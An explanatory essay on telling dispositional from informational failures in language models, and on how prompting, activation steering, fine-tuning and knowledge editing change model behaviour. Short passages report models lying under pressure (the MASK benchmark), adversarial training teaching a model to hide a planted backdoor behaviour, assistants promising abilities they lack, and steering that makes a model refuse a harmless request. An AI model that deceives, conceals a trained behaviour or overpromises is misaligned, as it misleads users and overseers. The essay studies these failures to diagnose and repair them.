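# Dispositional and informational failures in language models, and what steering, fine-tuning and prompting can repair

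## Four ways to change what a language model does

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. A program picks one piece, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Chat assistants and coding agents run on this loop. When one gives a wrong answer or takes a wrong action, the cause may be a fact the model lacks or a tendency in how it responds. Developers have four main ways to intervene: changing the text the model receives (prompting), altering its internal state while it runs (activation steering), training it further (fine-tuning), and overwriting a small, chosen part of its weights (knowledge editing).

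### Weights, context and activations

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, breaks a language model's computation into steps. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each a number; "cat" might become token 1777. A lookup table turns each number into a vector, a long list of numbers. In Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model used in many steering experiments, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in that model. A final matrix turns the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

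A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it:

vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Attention carries information from one position in the text to another, while the feed-forward block works on each position separately. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the feed-forward block often retrieves facts.

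A language model's weights are the numbers in its matrices, billions of them in most current models. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The context is all the text available to the model at a given moment, including what it has already written. The activations are the vectors the network computes from the weights and the context as it runs. Apart from small numerical noise, the same weights and context give the same probabilities for the next token, so changing those probabilities requires changing the weights, the context or the activations. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compare this to movement through a landscape, where fine-tuning reshapes the ground, prompting moves the starting point, and steering pushes the traveller off the path partway along.

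### Prompting

A prompt may contain an instruction ("answer in one sentence"), a fact ("the office moved to Leeds in March") or a few worked examples of a task. Developers usually put standing instructions in a system prompt, which is text that comes before anything the user writes. Researchers call it in-context learning when examples in the context lead a model to perform a new task. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) contrasts in-context learning with in-weights learning, in which training adjusts the weights.

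A new prompt changes the model's activations by changing the text it processes, but leaves the weights unchanged. The effect lasts only as long as the text remains in the context. Prompting requires no training or access to the model's internals, so it is the easiest of the four methods to try. However, the context has a maximum length, and Ostermann and colleagues point out that results can shift with the phrasing of an instruction or the order of the examples.

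### Activation steering

Steering changes the activations directly, usually by adding a vector to the residual stream at one layer. The most common way to find that vector is to take a difference of means. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) presents a widely used version. Braun's thesis contains a worked example of it, where the behaviour is short-sightedness, a preference for a small reward now over a larger one later.

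1. Collect contrasting prompts. One question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, as options labelled A and B. The experimenter makes two copies, one ending in the letter of the short-sighted answer and the other in the letter of the patient one. Braun used 250 such questions for each vector.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the activation at one layer, at the position of the answer letter. Braun took layer 13, so each recording is a list of 4,096 numbers.
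3. Average the recordings from the short-sighted copies, then average those from the patient copies.
4. Subtract the second average from the first. The wording of the question is the same in both copies, so most of its contribution cancels. What remains is the average difference between choosing the short-sighted answer and choosing the patient one. The short-sighted option should be A in some questions and B in others, or the vector will also pick up the difference between the letters.
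5. Multiply the result by a coefficient and add it to the same layer while the model generates text.

The last step has a short formula:

h' = h + m·d

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer for one token, and h' is the activation that replaces it. The steering vector d, from step 4, gives the direction of the change, and the coefficient m, a single number, sets its strength. A positive m moves the activation towards the behaviour, a negative m moves it away, and m = 0 leaves it unchanged. For example, if activations had two numbers instead of 4,096, and the short-sighted average were (3, 1) and the patient average (1, 1), then d would be (2, 0). If a new question produced the activation (0, 4) and m were 0.5, the steered activation would be (1, 4). All the later layers compute from the steered activation.

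Experimenters still have to choose the layer, the positions and the coefficient. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer on held-out questions to find where the vector had the most effect, and they added it only at positions after the user's prompt. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) instead adds it at every position, at a middle layer, so that half the network remains to process the change. It also rescales d to length 1, so that the coefficient alone sets the size of the push, and uses a run with the coefficient at zero as a control. The size of the push matters because a direction in activation space rarely corresponds to only one property. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses "collateral damage" to mean the unintended changes that a push causes along other directions.

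The idea that simple addition could meaningfully change behaviour rests on the linear representation hypothesis. In its weak form, the hypothesis is that some of the properties people care about correspond roughly to directions in activation space, and that distance along a direction indicates the strength of the property. The strong form extends this to all or nearly all properties, and Braun judges it almost certainly false for models of this kind. Steering requires only that the weak form hold for the behaviour at hand.

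### Reading a property and changing it

One way to get a direction is to take a difference of means. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) discusses this method alongside another, in which the experimenter trains a probe and uses its weights as the steering vector. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a language model's activations, and training it does not change the model. To build one for truthfulness, a researcher runs the model on many statements, records the activations, labels each recording "true" or "false", and fits a vector w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b, where h is the activation, is high for true statements and low for false ones.

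An accurate probe shows that information about the property is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues list several ways a probe can mislead. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The probe may also have learned something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. One safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels and see how much better the real one does. Testing whether the model uses the information requires intervening on the model, for example by removing the component of h along w and checking whether the output changes. If it changes, the model was probably relying on something in that direction. An unchanged output leaves the question open, because the model may carry the same information elsewhere.

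The best vector for detecting a property may also differ from the best vector for changing it, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) explains mathematically. A probe computes w·h from an activation h and its weights w, while steering adds a multiple of a vector to h. Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first is on average 1 higher when the property is present. The second has the same average either way, but for unrelated reasons it rises and falls almost in step with the first. A good probe subtracts most of the second number from the first to cancel the shared noise. If the two numbers vary equally and their correlation is 0.9, the best weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.9. Steering with those weights lowers the second number almost as much as it raises the first, although the second has nothing to do with the property. Steering with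 the difference of means, (1, 0), changes only the first number.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. For each example, the training program measures how probable the model made the desired text. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how to change each weight slightly so that the text becomes more probable, and updates the weights. These small changes accumulate over many repetitions. Supervised fine-tuning uses texts that show the desired output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training makes the first model more likely to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

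Full fine-tuning may alter every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources by freezing the original matrices and training a small addition to each, which is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 addition to it requires training only 65,536. Both methods require backward as well as forward passes through the model, whereas extracting a steering vector by difference of means requires only forward passes.

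The developer chooses the training examples but does not control which weights change or what other behavior changes as a result. Examples written to teach a fact also share a tone, a length and a confident way of answering, and the model can learn all of these along with the fact.

### Knowledge editing

Knowledge editing also changes weights, but its aim is much narrower. Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (United States, president, a name), and try to replace only the object. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) lists the usual standards: only the targeted fact should change, the edit should touch few weights, the model should still give the new fact when the prompt is rephrased, and the model's overall quality should not suffer.

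One large family of methods first locates the weights that matter for a fact and then edits them. To locate them, researchers interfere with activations at different places in the network and watch where this affects the model's recall of the fact. The edit usually falls on the second matrix of a feed-forward block in an early layer. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes the underlying picture, in which such a matrix works as a memory of keys and values. The key k is a vector that the network computes at the last token of the subject's name. The matrix W turns it into a value v = Wk, which carries information towards the answer. The editor finds a new value v* that makes the model produce the new object, and then changes W so that the old key leads to it. The simplest change that does this is

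W' = W + (v* − v)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Practical methods add terms that protect other facts. Even the simple version is more selective than a steering vector, which adds the same m·d to every input. For any other input x, the edited matrix adds (v* − v) in proportion to how strongly x points along k, and adds nothing when x and k are perpendicular.

*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) also describes a different kind of editing, which trains a second network to make ordinary fine-tuning updates more targeted.

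| Intervention | What changes | How long the change lasts | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The context | While the text stays in the context | Ability to send text to the model |
| Activation steering | Activations, usually at one layer | While the vector is being added | Ability to read and alter activations during a run |
| Fine-tuning | Many or all weights, or a small trained addition | Until someone restores the old weights or removes the addition | The weights, or a provider's training service; training examples |
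| Knowledge editing | Chosen weights, often in one or a few layers | Until someone restores the old weights | The weights and, for locating facts, the activations |

### Agents, tools and harnesses

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a system that uses a model to act over several steps, with feedback from the world between them. A tool is anything the system can run on the model's behalf, such as a web search, a file reader or a command line. The harness is the software around the model that makes this possible. *Harness Engineering* (2026) defines the relation as agent = model + harness. In Anthropic's coding product, for example, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness. Some writers call all or part of the harness a "scaffold", and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that "harness", the newer word, still has no single definition.

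*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the cycle. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The harness sends the model the request and descriptions of the available tools. The model's reply contains a tool call, a piece of text that only requests a tool and specifies what to run it on, such as a file to open. The harness checks whether its rules permit the call and, if they do, runs the tool, appends the result to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer or the harness stops it, for instance at a limit on the number of steps.

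The harness therefore controls much of the context, including which files and error messages reach the model and in what form. When a conversation grows too long to fit, the harness may replace the older part with a summary, which can lose details. A developer can change an agent's behaviour considerably by rewriting the harness, without changing any weights. Tools also let an agent find facts that are in neither the weights nor the user's message, by searching or reading a file, provided that the model issues the call and the harness returns the result.

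## What makes a failure dispositional or informational

An agent may not use a tool even when the tool would give it a fact it needs. Suppose an agent has to tell a passenger the departure gate. It hasn't been given the gate but could read the departure board. Instead, it guesses and gets the gate wrong. One developer might blame the missing fact and another the failure to look. Both are partly right. Asking which changes would have prevented the error is easier than settling on the "real" cause.

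A failure is dispositional if changing the model's tendencies would remove it without changing the model's information. A failure is informational if supplying or correcting a relevant fact would remove it without changing the model's tendencies. A tendency is how often the model responds in a certain way to a kind of situation, such as how often it checks, guesses, refuses or agrees with the user. The model's information is what it has at the start of the run, so anything it finds by searching counts as a result of its tendencies. If a fact is in the weights but the model doesn't recall it when asked, a prompt that restates the fact still counts as supplying it.

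Neither term is standard. Researchers draw similar lines under other names, and none of those lines falls in quite the same place.

### The possible outcomes

A developer can make each change alone, then both together, and see whether the failure goes away.

| Supply the fact only | Change the tendency only | Make both changes | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Both dispositional and informational |
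| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Dispositional only |
| Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Informational only |
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Mixed: needs both repairs |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Capability failure |

The agent that guessed when it could have read the board belongs in the top row. A failure is mixed if, for example, an agent ignores messages sent after its itinerary and nobody has yet sent the new gate. Fixing that failure requires both sending the gate and getting the agent to read later messages.

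If a model has the right facts and tendencies but still fails, the failure is one of capability. For example, the agent might know the gate and try to work out whether the passenger can reach it in time, but get the arithmetic wrong. A developer should first rule out a fault in the harness, because even a competent model will fail if the software cuts off its reply.

A model picks its words by probability, so it may fail once and succeed on the next run even if nothing has changed. A single success after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked, and testing it requires comparing success rates over many runs. Philosophers have met the same difficulty with dispositions in general. *Minkish dispositions* discusses dispositions that a thing has even though it might not display them under the right stimulus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes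 an account by Manley and Wasserman on which a thing has a disposition if it would respond that way in a suitable proportion of cases. By that standard, an agent that checks the board 99 times in 100 has the tendency to check, and its one lapse is a random slip. Raising the rate to 100% would remove the slip too, so the boundary between a slip and a weak tendency depends on the error rate a developer will accept.

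### The departure gate in numbers

Let the airport have 20 gates, and let the agent guess evenly among them when it does not check. A guess is then right 5% of the time. The board is reliable, and the agent reports whatever it reads there. If c is the share of runs in which it checks,

success rate = c + (1 − c) × 0.05

An agent that checks in 10% of runs succeeds in 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5% of them. One that checks in 90% of runs succeeds in 90.5%. The gain of 76 percentage points comes entirely from a change in tendency, since both agents start with the same information. Telling the agent the gate would raise the success rate to 100% at any value of c, provided the agent uses the information.

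Without the board, the agent succeeds 5% of the time whatever its tendencies, because it has nothing to check. The failure is now purely informational even though the model hasn't changed, so the label applies to a failure in a particular setting. The label also depends on what counts as failing. An agent without a board could learn to say that it does not know the gate, and it would then never name a gate, right or wrong. This change of tendency is enough if the developer only wants to prevent wrong answers, but if passengers are supposed to learn their gate, the agent needs to be given the correct one.

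In a variant, the itinerary shows gate 7, but the airline has since moved the flight to gate 12. An agent that trusts the itinerary names gate 7 instead of guessing whenever it does not check, so its success rate is c. For the agent that rarely checks, this is 10%, slightly worse than with no itinerary. Correcting the entry to gate 12 repairs the failure completely. Saying only that the gate is no longer 7 works for some agents but hardly at all for others. An agent that looks at the board whenever it does not know the gate will now look, without any change in its tendencies. If an agent guesses whenever it does not know, it will pick among the other 19 gates and be right 5.3% of the time.

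### Older and neighbouring distinctions

Philosophers often explain an action by pairing a belief with a desire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes a general division of mental attitudes into belief-like and desire-like ones. The distinction is usually explained by "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2009) gives the example of Galahad, who hates Paraguayans and wants to destroy them. A well-meaning acquaintance has convinced him that the way to do it is to stick pins in their flag. This false belief keeps him harmless, and correcting it would make him dangerous. The same could happen with a model, so a developer who supplies a missing fact should check for new failures as well as whether the old one has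 stopped.

Dispositions include more than desires. A tennis player can be disposed to double-fault without wanting to, and an agent can be disposed to guess even if guessing serves none of its goals.

For the same reason, the distinction differs from one that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, drew in 2018. He called an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An AI that buys apples because it mistakenly believes the person likes them is still aligned. Christiano restated the idea on the podcast AXRP in 2021 under the name "intent alignment". An AI that is aligned in this sense can still fail through ignorance or lack of skill, and it can also have many dispositional failures. The agent that guesses the gate, for example, may be trying to help but have a bad habit. Its failure would then be dispositional even though the agent is aligned in Christiano's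 sense.

Researchers who test models often separate capability from propensity, meaning a systematic tendency to behave in some way. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) notes that the EU AI Code of Practice suggests taking propensities into account. The difference has a mathematical side, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, work out. More capability should never hurt, so a standard model of success rises steadily with it:

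P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's capability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1. A tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. For tendencies they therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the ideal band, and A scales the peak to 1. One question offers a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars, and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The second option is worth the most on average, 15 dollars, but a model that is too risk-averse will choose the first and one that is too risk-seeking will choose the third. An agent that keeps rereading the departure board until its flight has left is also above its ideal band, because its tendency to check is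 too strong.

Ultracrepidarianism is the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. A classifier was trained to predict whether models would correctly handle 360 questions, half of which the accompanying text did not answer. Using ratings of the capabilities each question demanded, it had an average accuracy score of about 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. Adding ratings of the ideal range of ultracrepidarianism for each question raised the score by about 0.02. This gain is real but small, and it doesn't show that the failures can be repaired.

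"Capability" in this literature usually includes knowledge as well as skill, so the term merges informational failures with capability failures. The distinction between honesty and accuracy is closer to the one between dispositional and informational failures. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) call a model inaccurate when its belief is false, and say it lies when it states something other than its belief in order to mislead. They define belief by behaviour, as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive. For each of 1,500 examples, they pressured the model to lie, for instance by having it write publicity for a client with something to hide. They also asked about the same fact neutrally three times, and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. A second model extracted the claim from each reply so that a program could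 compare the claims.

The pressure prompts offered no "new evidence", because that might have changed the model's belief itself. This kept information fixed, as the counterfactual test requires. Ten well-known models of the time lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples. The same model had given a different answer without the pressure, so a missing fact cannot explain the lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

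Work on agents tends to sort failures by whether the necessary information was in the context. *ACCORD* (2026) calls a failure "incomplete" if the agent acted before acquiring the information it needed, and "overlooked" if the information was in the context but the agent did not use it. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) similarly separates insufficient context from a "context miss". These labels are useful, but they do not correspond directly to informational and dispositional failures. *ACCORD* found incomplete information behind 8 of 30 failures on a benchmark of simulated household tasks and 11 of 30 on one of simulated apps, using an agent built on GPT-5-mini. In the recurring patterns, the agent had never looked for the information, so where it was available, the failure was dispositional as well as informational. An agent might overlook a fact because it tends to be careless or because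 its model cannot handle a long context.

### Removing a tendency or masking it

"Changing a tendency" can mean changing the disposition itself or changing only the behaviour. In the philosophers' stock example, a fragile glass in packing material does not break when struck, yet most people would say that it is as fragile as ever. The packing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a masker, blocks the process that leads from the blow to the breaking. A fink removes the disposition itself, as when a device makes a live wire dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it. A mimicker produces the behaviour where the disposition is absent. A harness that automatically reads the board before every answer is a mimicker of careful checking, because it raises the success rate without making the model more inclined to check.

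Steering looks most like masking, as when packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking, because the old behaviour returns as soon as the steering vector is removed. The comparison is imperfect because packing is outside the glass, while a steering vector acts inside the network, and philosophers disagree about whether anything inside an object can mask its dispositions. Those who think it can't would say that a steered model has different tendencies while the steering lasts. Some philosophers similarly say that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, but not when struck with it. A developer can accept either description, as long as it includes whether the vector is on.

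Some experimental evidence suggests that the old tendency remains active during steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain ordinary things while pushing their activations towards an unrelated topic. In 3.8% of its responses, Llama-3.3-70B broke off, said that it had made a mistake, and gave a better answer while the steering vector was still active. In one case, it was asked about probability while being steered towards body positions. It began with standing and sitting, stopped, and then explained probability fairly well. Four smaller models corrected themselves in this way in under 1% of responses.

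An unsteered model given an off-topic opening also corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, so the correction is largely a reaction to the off-topic text itself. But steered models also stayed on topic afterwards better than the on-topic text alone could explain. The vectors tested here were distractions, and models might resist a vector for refusal or flattery less.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) find in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that a network's layers draw activations towards particular regions, or basins. Llama 3 8B Instruct has one basin for refusing and one for complying, and pushing the activation into the refusal basin at a single token was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. On this account, steering moves the activation from one basin to another. The basins come from the weights, so steering leaves the compliance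 basin in place, which fits masking better than removal.

Training changes a model's weights but is not guaranteed to remove a behaviour. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, cites 2024 experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which adversarial training could teach a model to hide a planted behaviour instead of losing it. Zare compares this to Aristotle's distinction between the virtuous person and the merely continent one, who acts well against a contrary inclination. The two may behave identically until something disturbs them. Zare therefore proposes disturbing a model's activations for a sustained period, then measuring whether the model returns to good behaviour once the disturbance stops, in contexts that do not repeat the original prompt. The control is a second model that behaves equally well for a different reason, such as a prompt, and the test fails to distinguish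 the two models if both recover alike.

### Hard cases

Some of the facts a model gets wrong are about itself. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studied assistants that promise what they cannot do, such as reminding the user tomorrow when they have no way to act tomorrow. With no tools and no description of their situation, models made such promises in 35.5% to 59.7% of replies, depending on the model. Stating the true environment lowered the failure rate for every category of promise, so at least some of the failures came from missing information rather than a habit of overpromising. Giving the assistants a scheduler also helped, though it made the promises true without changing the tendency to make them. The failure rate was 14.8% with a scheduler, compared with 32.8% with tools that kept nothing for later.

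The opposite error is denying an ability the model has. *Ignava negatio*, a forum post, attributes this to a kind of laziness and places it among failures where the truth is available to the model but the model does not use it. Under the counterfactual test, the failure could be either dispositional or informational. If telling the model that it has the ability is enough to make it try, the failure was informational.

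Mistakes about the situation work similarly. Zare points out that two agents with identical dispositions can act differently because one has misread the circumstances. Correcting the misreading repairs that failure. But if the agent keeps misreading circumstances that the context describes plainly, it already has the facts, and the fault lies in how it reads or what it is able to read.

Some failures have two causes, each sufficient alone. Say the itinerary shows the wrong gate, and the agent also has a habit of answering "gate 1" to passengers who sound hurried. Correct the itinerary and a hurried passenger still hears "gate 1". Cure the habit and the agent reads out the old gate. A developer who tries the repairs one at a time will see no improvement and may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the capability. Friend, in *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions*, analyses masks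 and mimickers with equations for how one factor depends on others, and the same method helps here. Let F be 1 if the agent has the right fact and 0 if not, and let T be 1 if its tendency is good and 0 if not. With two sufficient causes,

success = min(F, T)

so both must be 1. When the agent has no gate but could read the board, success = max(F, T), and either repair is enough.

A tendency to trust bad sources is harder to classify. An agent that believes a travel forum over the airline will repeatedly name wrong gates. Each error is informational, since giving the agent the correct gate fixes it, but the pattern looks dispositional because the other errors remain. However, telling the agent that the forum is often out of date might end the whole pattern without retraining. In that case, the tendency may have been only a false belief about the forum.

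### The objection that tendencies are beliefs

A sceptic could go further and redescribe any disposition as a belief. On this view, the agent that guesses believes that checking is a waste of time, and the model that flatters its users believes that they want flattery. Beliefs can also be redescribed as dispositions. As Mumford observes in *Dispositions* (1998), having a belief involves being disposed to act appropriately in certain circumstances. If both redescriptions are right, there seems to be no difference between beliefs and dispositions.

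The definitions depend on two kinds of change that a developer can try, though, not on two kinds of inner state. If the agent guesses because it believes checking is pointless, it should check more often once it learns that guesses are right 5% of the time and the board is always right. If it does check more often, the sceptic was right about this agent and its failure was informational. But if it can repeat both facts when asked and still guesses, calling the habit a belief does not help the developer predict how to repair it.

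A weakness of this reply is that one sentence can both inform a model and change its tendencies. "The board is always right" states a fact, but a model may also take it as a hint to check the board. Prompts can shift tendencies a great deal. *EigenBench* (2025) combined five models with five personas, including a utilitarian and a corporate one, and computed a trust score for each combination. The persona prompt accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the underlying model for 21%. A fair test would therefore compare the fact with an instruction that adds no information, such as "check before you answer", and with an irrelevant fact of similar length and tone.

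Some sentences are still hard to classify, such as "You ought to check the board." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over whether judgements like this, about what is good or obligatory, can move a person to act without any prior desire. It is safer to class the sentence with instructions, because nothing a passenger could find out at the airport would show it to be false.

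## Facts a model has but does not use

The departure gate was a fact that the agent either had or lacked, but many cases are less clear-cut. A model may have the information it needs, in its weights or in the context, and still answer wrongly. For example, it may answer one question correctly and then fail another that depends on the same fact, or it may ignore something the user said three turns earlier.

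### Encoded facts and known facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but cannot produce on demand. They treat a fact as a statement that links two things, in the order in which the source text mentions them. One example is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question names the band and asks for the club, while a reverse question names the club and asks for the band. The model answers each question q eight times, a second model marks the answers, and the question gets a grade:

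g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

The model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5. It *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of two prompts that resemble its training text. Both prompts reproduce the source article up to the point where the answer would appear, typically about 100 words. In one, the model finishes the sentence, and in the other, a question replaces the sentence. The model *knows* the fact if it passes all four ordinary questions about it, two direct and two reverse, in different wordings.

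"Thinking" here means writing intermediate text before answering. The researchers switched it off when they measured encoding, because a model might use it to work out a fact it had never stored. They measured knowledge both with and without thinking, which gives five profiles.

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
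| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The WikiProfile benchmark has 2,150 facts with ten questions about each, four of them multiple-choice. An automated pipeline drew the facts from a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia pages and discarded any that were easy to guess, might change over time or had more than one right answer. Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI produced about 4.5 million answers.

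The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encode 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they cannot recall 25–33% of them, and even with thinking they miss 11–12%. Thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts that these models encode but cannot recall without it, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they do not encode. This difference should be smaller if thinking mainly helped models work out answers from other facts or make luckier guesses.

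Increasing a model's size improves storage more than recall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85% to 23% of facts. Recall failures became more common, because the larger model could not produce many of the additional facts it stored when asked.

Obscure facts are especially hard to recall, even when models encode them. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth, but it directly recalls 84.6% of the popular facts it encodes and only 63.3% of the obscure ones. Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalls 82.9% of encoded facts when the question follows the order of the source and 74% when the question reverses it. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder for any of the 13 models, so models can often recognise an answer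 they fail to produce.

Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing any question, independently of the others. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66% of them, which is close to the figures for the strongest models. Four questions about the same fact are not independent, so the effect should be smaller. The difference in definitions also cannot explain why reversing a question lowers accuracy when the model has to write the answer but not when it has to pick one. Still, the figure of "a quarter to a third of facts" depends on a strict standard of knowing, and a user who asks one question about each fact will see fewer failures. Wikipedia is also a favourable source for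 encoding, since developers are likely to prioritise it in training. A company's internal documents may well be missing from the weights.

### Whether a recall failure is informational

A recall failure is informational under the counterfactual test, since restating the fact in the prompt should repair it. The label also fits the user's position, because a user who is given the wrong club for Oasis has the same problem whether the model never stored the fact or stored it but failed to recall it. A search tool that returns the fact helps in both cases.

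But the label "informational" can lead a developer to collect more training data or train a larger model, and the Gemma results suggest that neither will do much for facts the model has already stored. Calderon and colleagues recommend working on how models use what they encode, through later training or more computation at the time of answering. The encoding prompts also support this approach, because they bring out the answer by restoring the text around it, without stating it. That text is information too, so the prompts' success doesn't make the failure dispositional, but it does suggest that the answer was already in the weights.

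If a model can decide how long to think, and it gives a wrong answer that longer thinking would have corrected, then changing its tendency to answer too quickly is enough to repair the failure. Stating the fact is also enough, so the failure is both dispositional and informational. In the experiment, though, the researchers switched thinking off where the model had such a setting. A model that isn't allowed to think answers quickly because of its settings, not because of a tendency.

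It seems most reasonable to call every recall failure informational, and to call it dispositional as well if the model could have thought longer and did not. The 11–12% of facts that the model cannot recall even with thinking are then informational failures only, unless someone finds another habit that lets it recall the stored ones. It is still worth reserving the word "missing" for facts that the model does not encode, because failures to encode and failures to recall need different training.

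### Information that stays in the context

A fact in the context is easier to study than one in the weights, because the experimenter can see exactly where it is. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) uses conversations in which a user looks for, say, a cheap restaurant in the north of a city, and the model has to write a database query. A query consists of slots, such as price range and area, and their values, such as "cheap" and "north". The experiments tested eight models from four families, with 7 billion to about 70 billion parameters.

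Just before a model writes its query, a probe can tell fairly well which slots the query should contain, but it identifies the right value only 18–31% of the time. At the words where the user first gave the value, a probe identifies it 96–99% of the time. Values therefore seem to stay where the user mentioned them until the model uses them. To test whether the model retrieves them from there, the researchers blocked attention from later positions to those words. The share of correct values fell from 47–61%, depending on the model, to 20–24%. Blocking other passages of the same length made almost no difference.

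This arrangement causes trouble when users change their minds. If a user first asks for somewhere cheap and later for somewhere moderately priced, both values remain readable where they were mentioned, and the old one still influences the model. Hiding the mention of a value lowered the log probability the model gave it. When the user had already replaced that value, the drop was still about 43% as large as when the value was current.

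Dokme and Heck then sorted the cases in which a model left a required slot out of its query. If the probe finds no sign of the slot just before the query, they call the omission a *structure* error. If the probe does find the slot, they supply its name and compare how probable the model makes each candidate value. The omission is a *binding* error if a wrong value is most probable, and a *deployment* error if the right value is. They class cases without a clear result as ambiguous.

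In the next experiment, the researchers kept the query the model had written, added the name of the missing slot but not its value (in effect, "price range:"), and let the model fill in the rest.

| Type of omission | Cases, Qwen 7B | Repaired, Qwen 7B | Repaired, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 197 | 93.4% | 48.6% |
| Structure | 230 | 47.8% | 12.5% |
| Binding | 38 | 13.2% | 3.6% |
| Ambiguous | 222 | 55.4% | 13.3% |

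The ranking follows partly from how deployment errors are defined. An omission counts as one only if the model favours the right value once it has the slot's name, and the repair is to supply that name. The sizes of the categories are more informative. In 197 of Qwen's 687 omissions, the model had represented the slot and could pick out the value, but the query contained neither.

These deployment errors look dispositional, because the user had already given the value and the added slot name did not indicate which value was right. It makes more sense to treat a model as already having whatever its context plainly states, even though reminding it of the price range just before it searches would probably help too. When a fact is in the weights but the model does not recall it, a reminder counts as supplying it, but applying that rule to the context would make nearly every oversight informational,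 including an agent's failure to read the line directly above. An agent that never fetches a fact is different, because the fact is not in its context.

Binding errors look more like a lack of skill. The model has both values and must work out which one currently applies. A separate test used pairs of conversations that differed only in a final cue. The share of pairs in which a model got both right ranged from 2.7% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen to 72.1% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Hiding the outdated mention repaired 17 of 28 queries in which Qwen had used an old value and 47 of 121 for Llama 8B, while hiding random or unrelated text repaired 7–11%. But the researchers had to know which mention was outdated, and a system that could identify it would not have the problem.

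They also built a small controller that uses the probe to decide which slots belong in a query and takes the values from the user's words. Across five models, it raised the share of exactly correct queries from 31.8% to 62.1%. It restored 83% of deployment omissions but only 13% of binding omissions, which fits the view that these are separate problems. The share of successful conversations rose from 27.2% to 37.1%. Queries built from the user's true requirements raised it to only 42.3%, so many conversations failed for reasons other than losing track of what the user wanted.

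### Hallucination as a missing fact plus a guess

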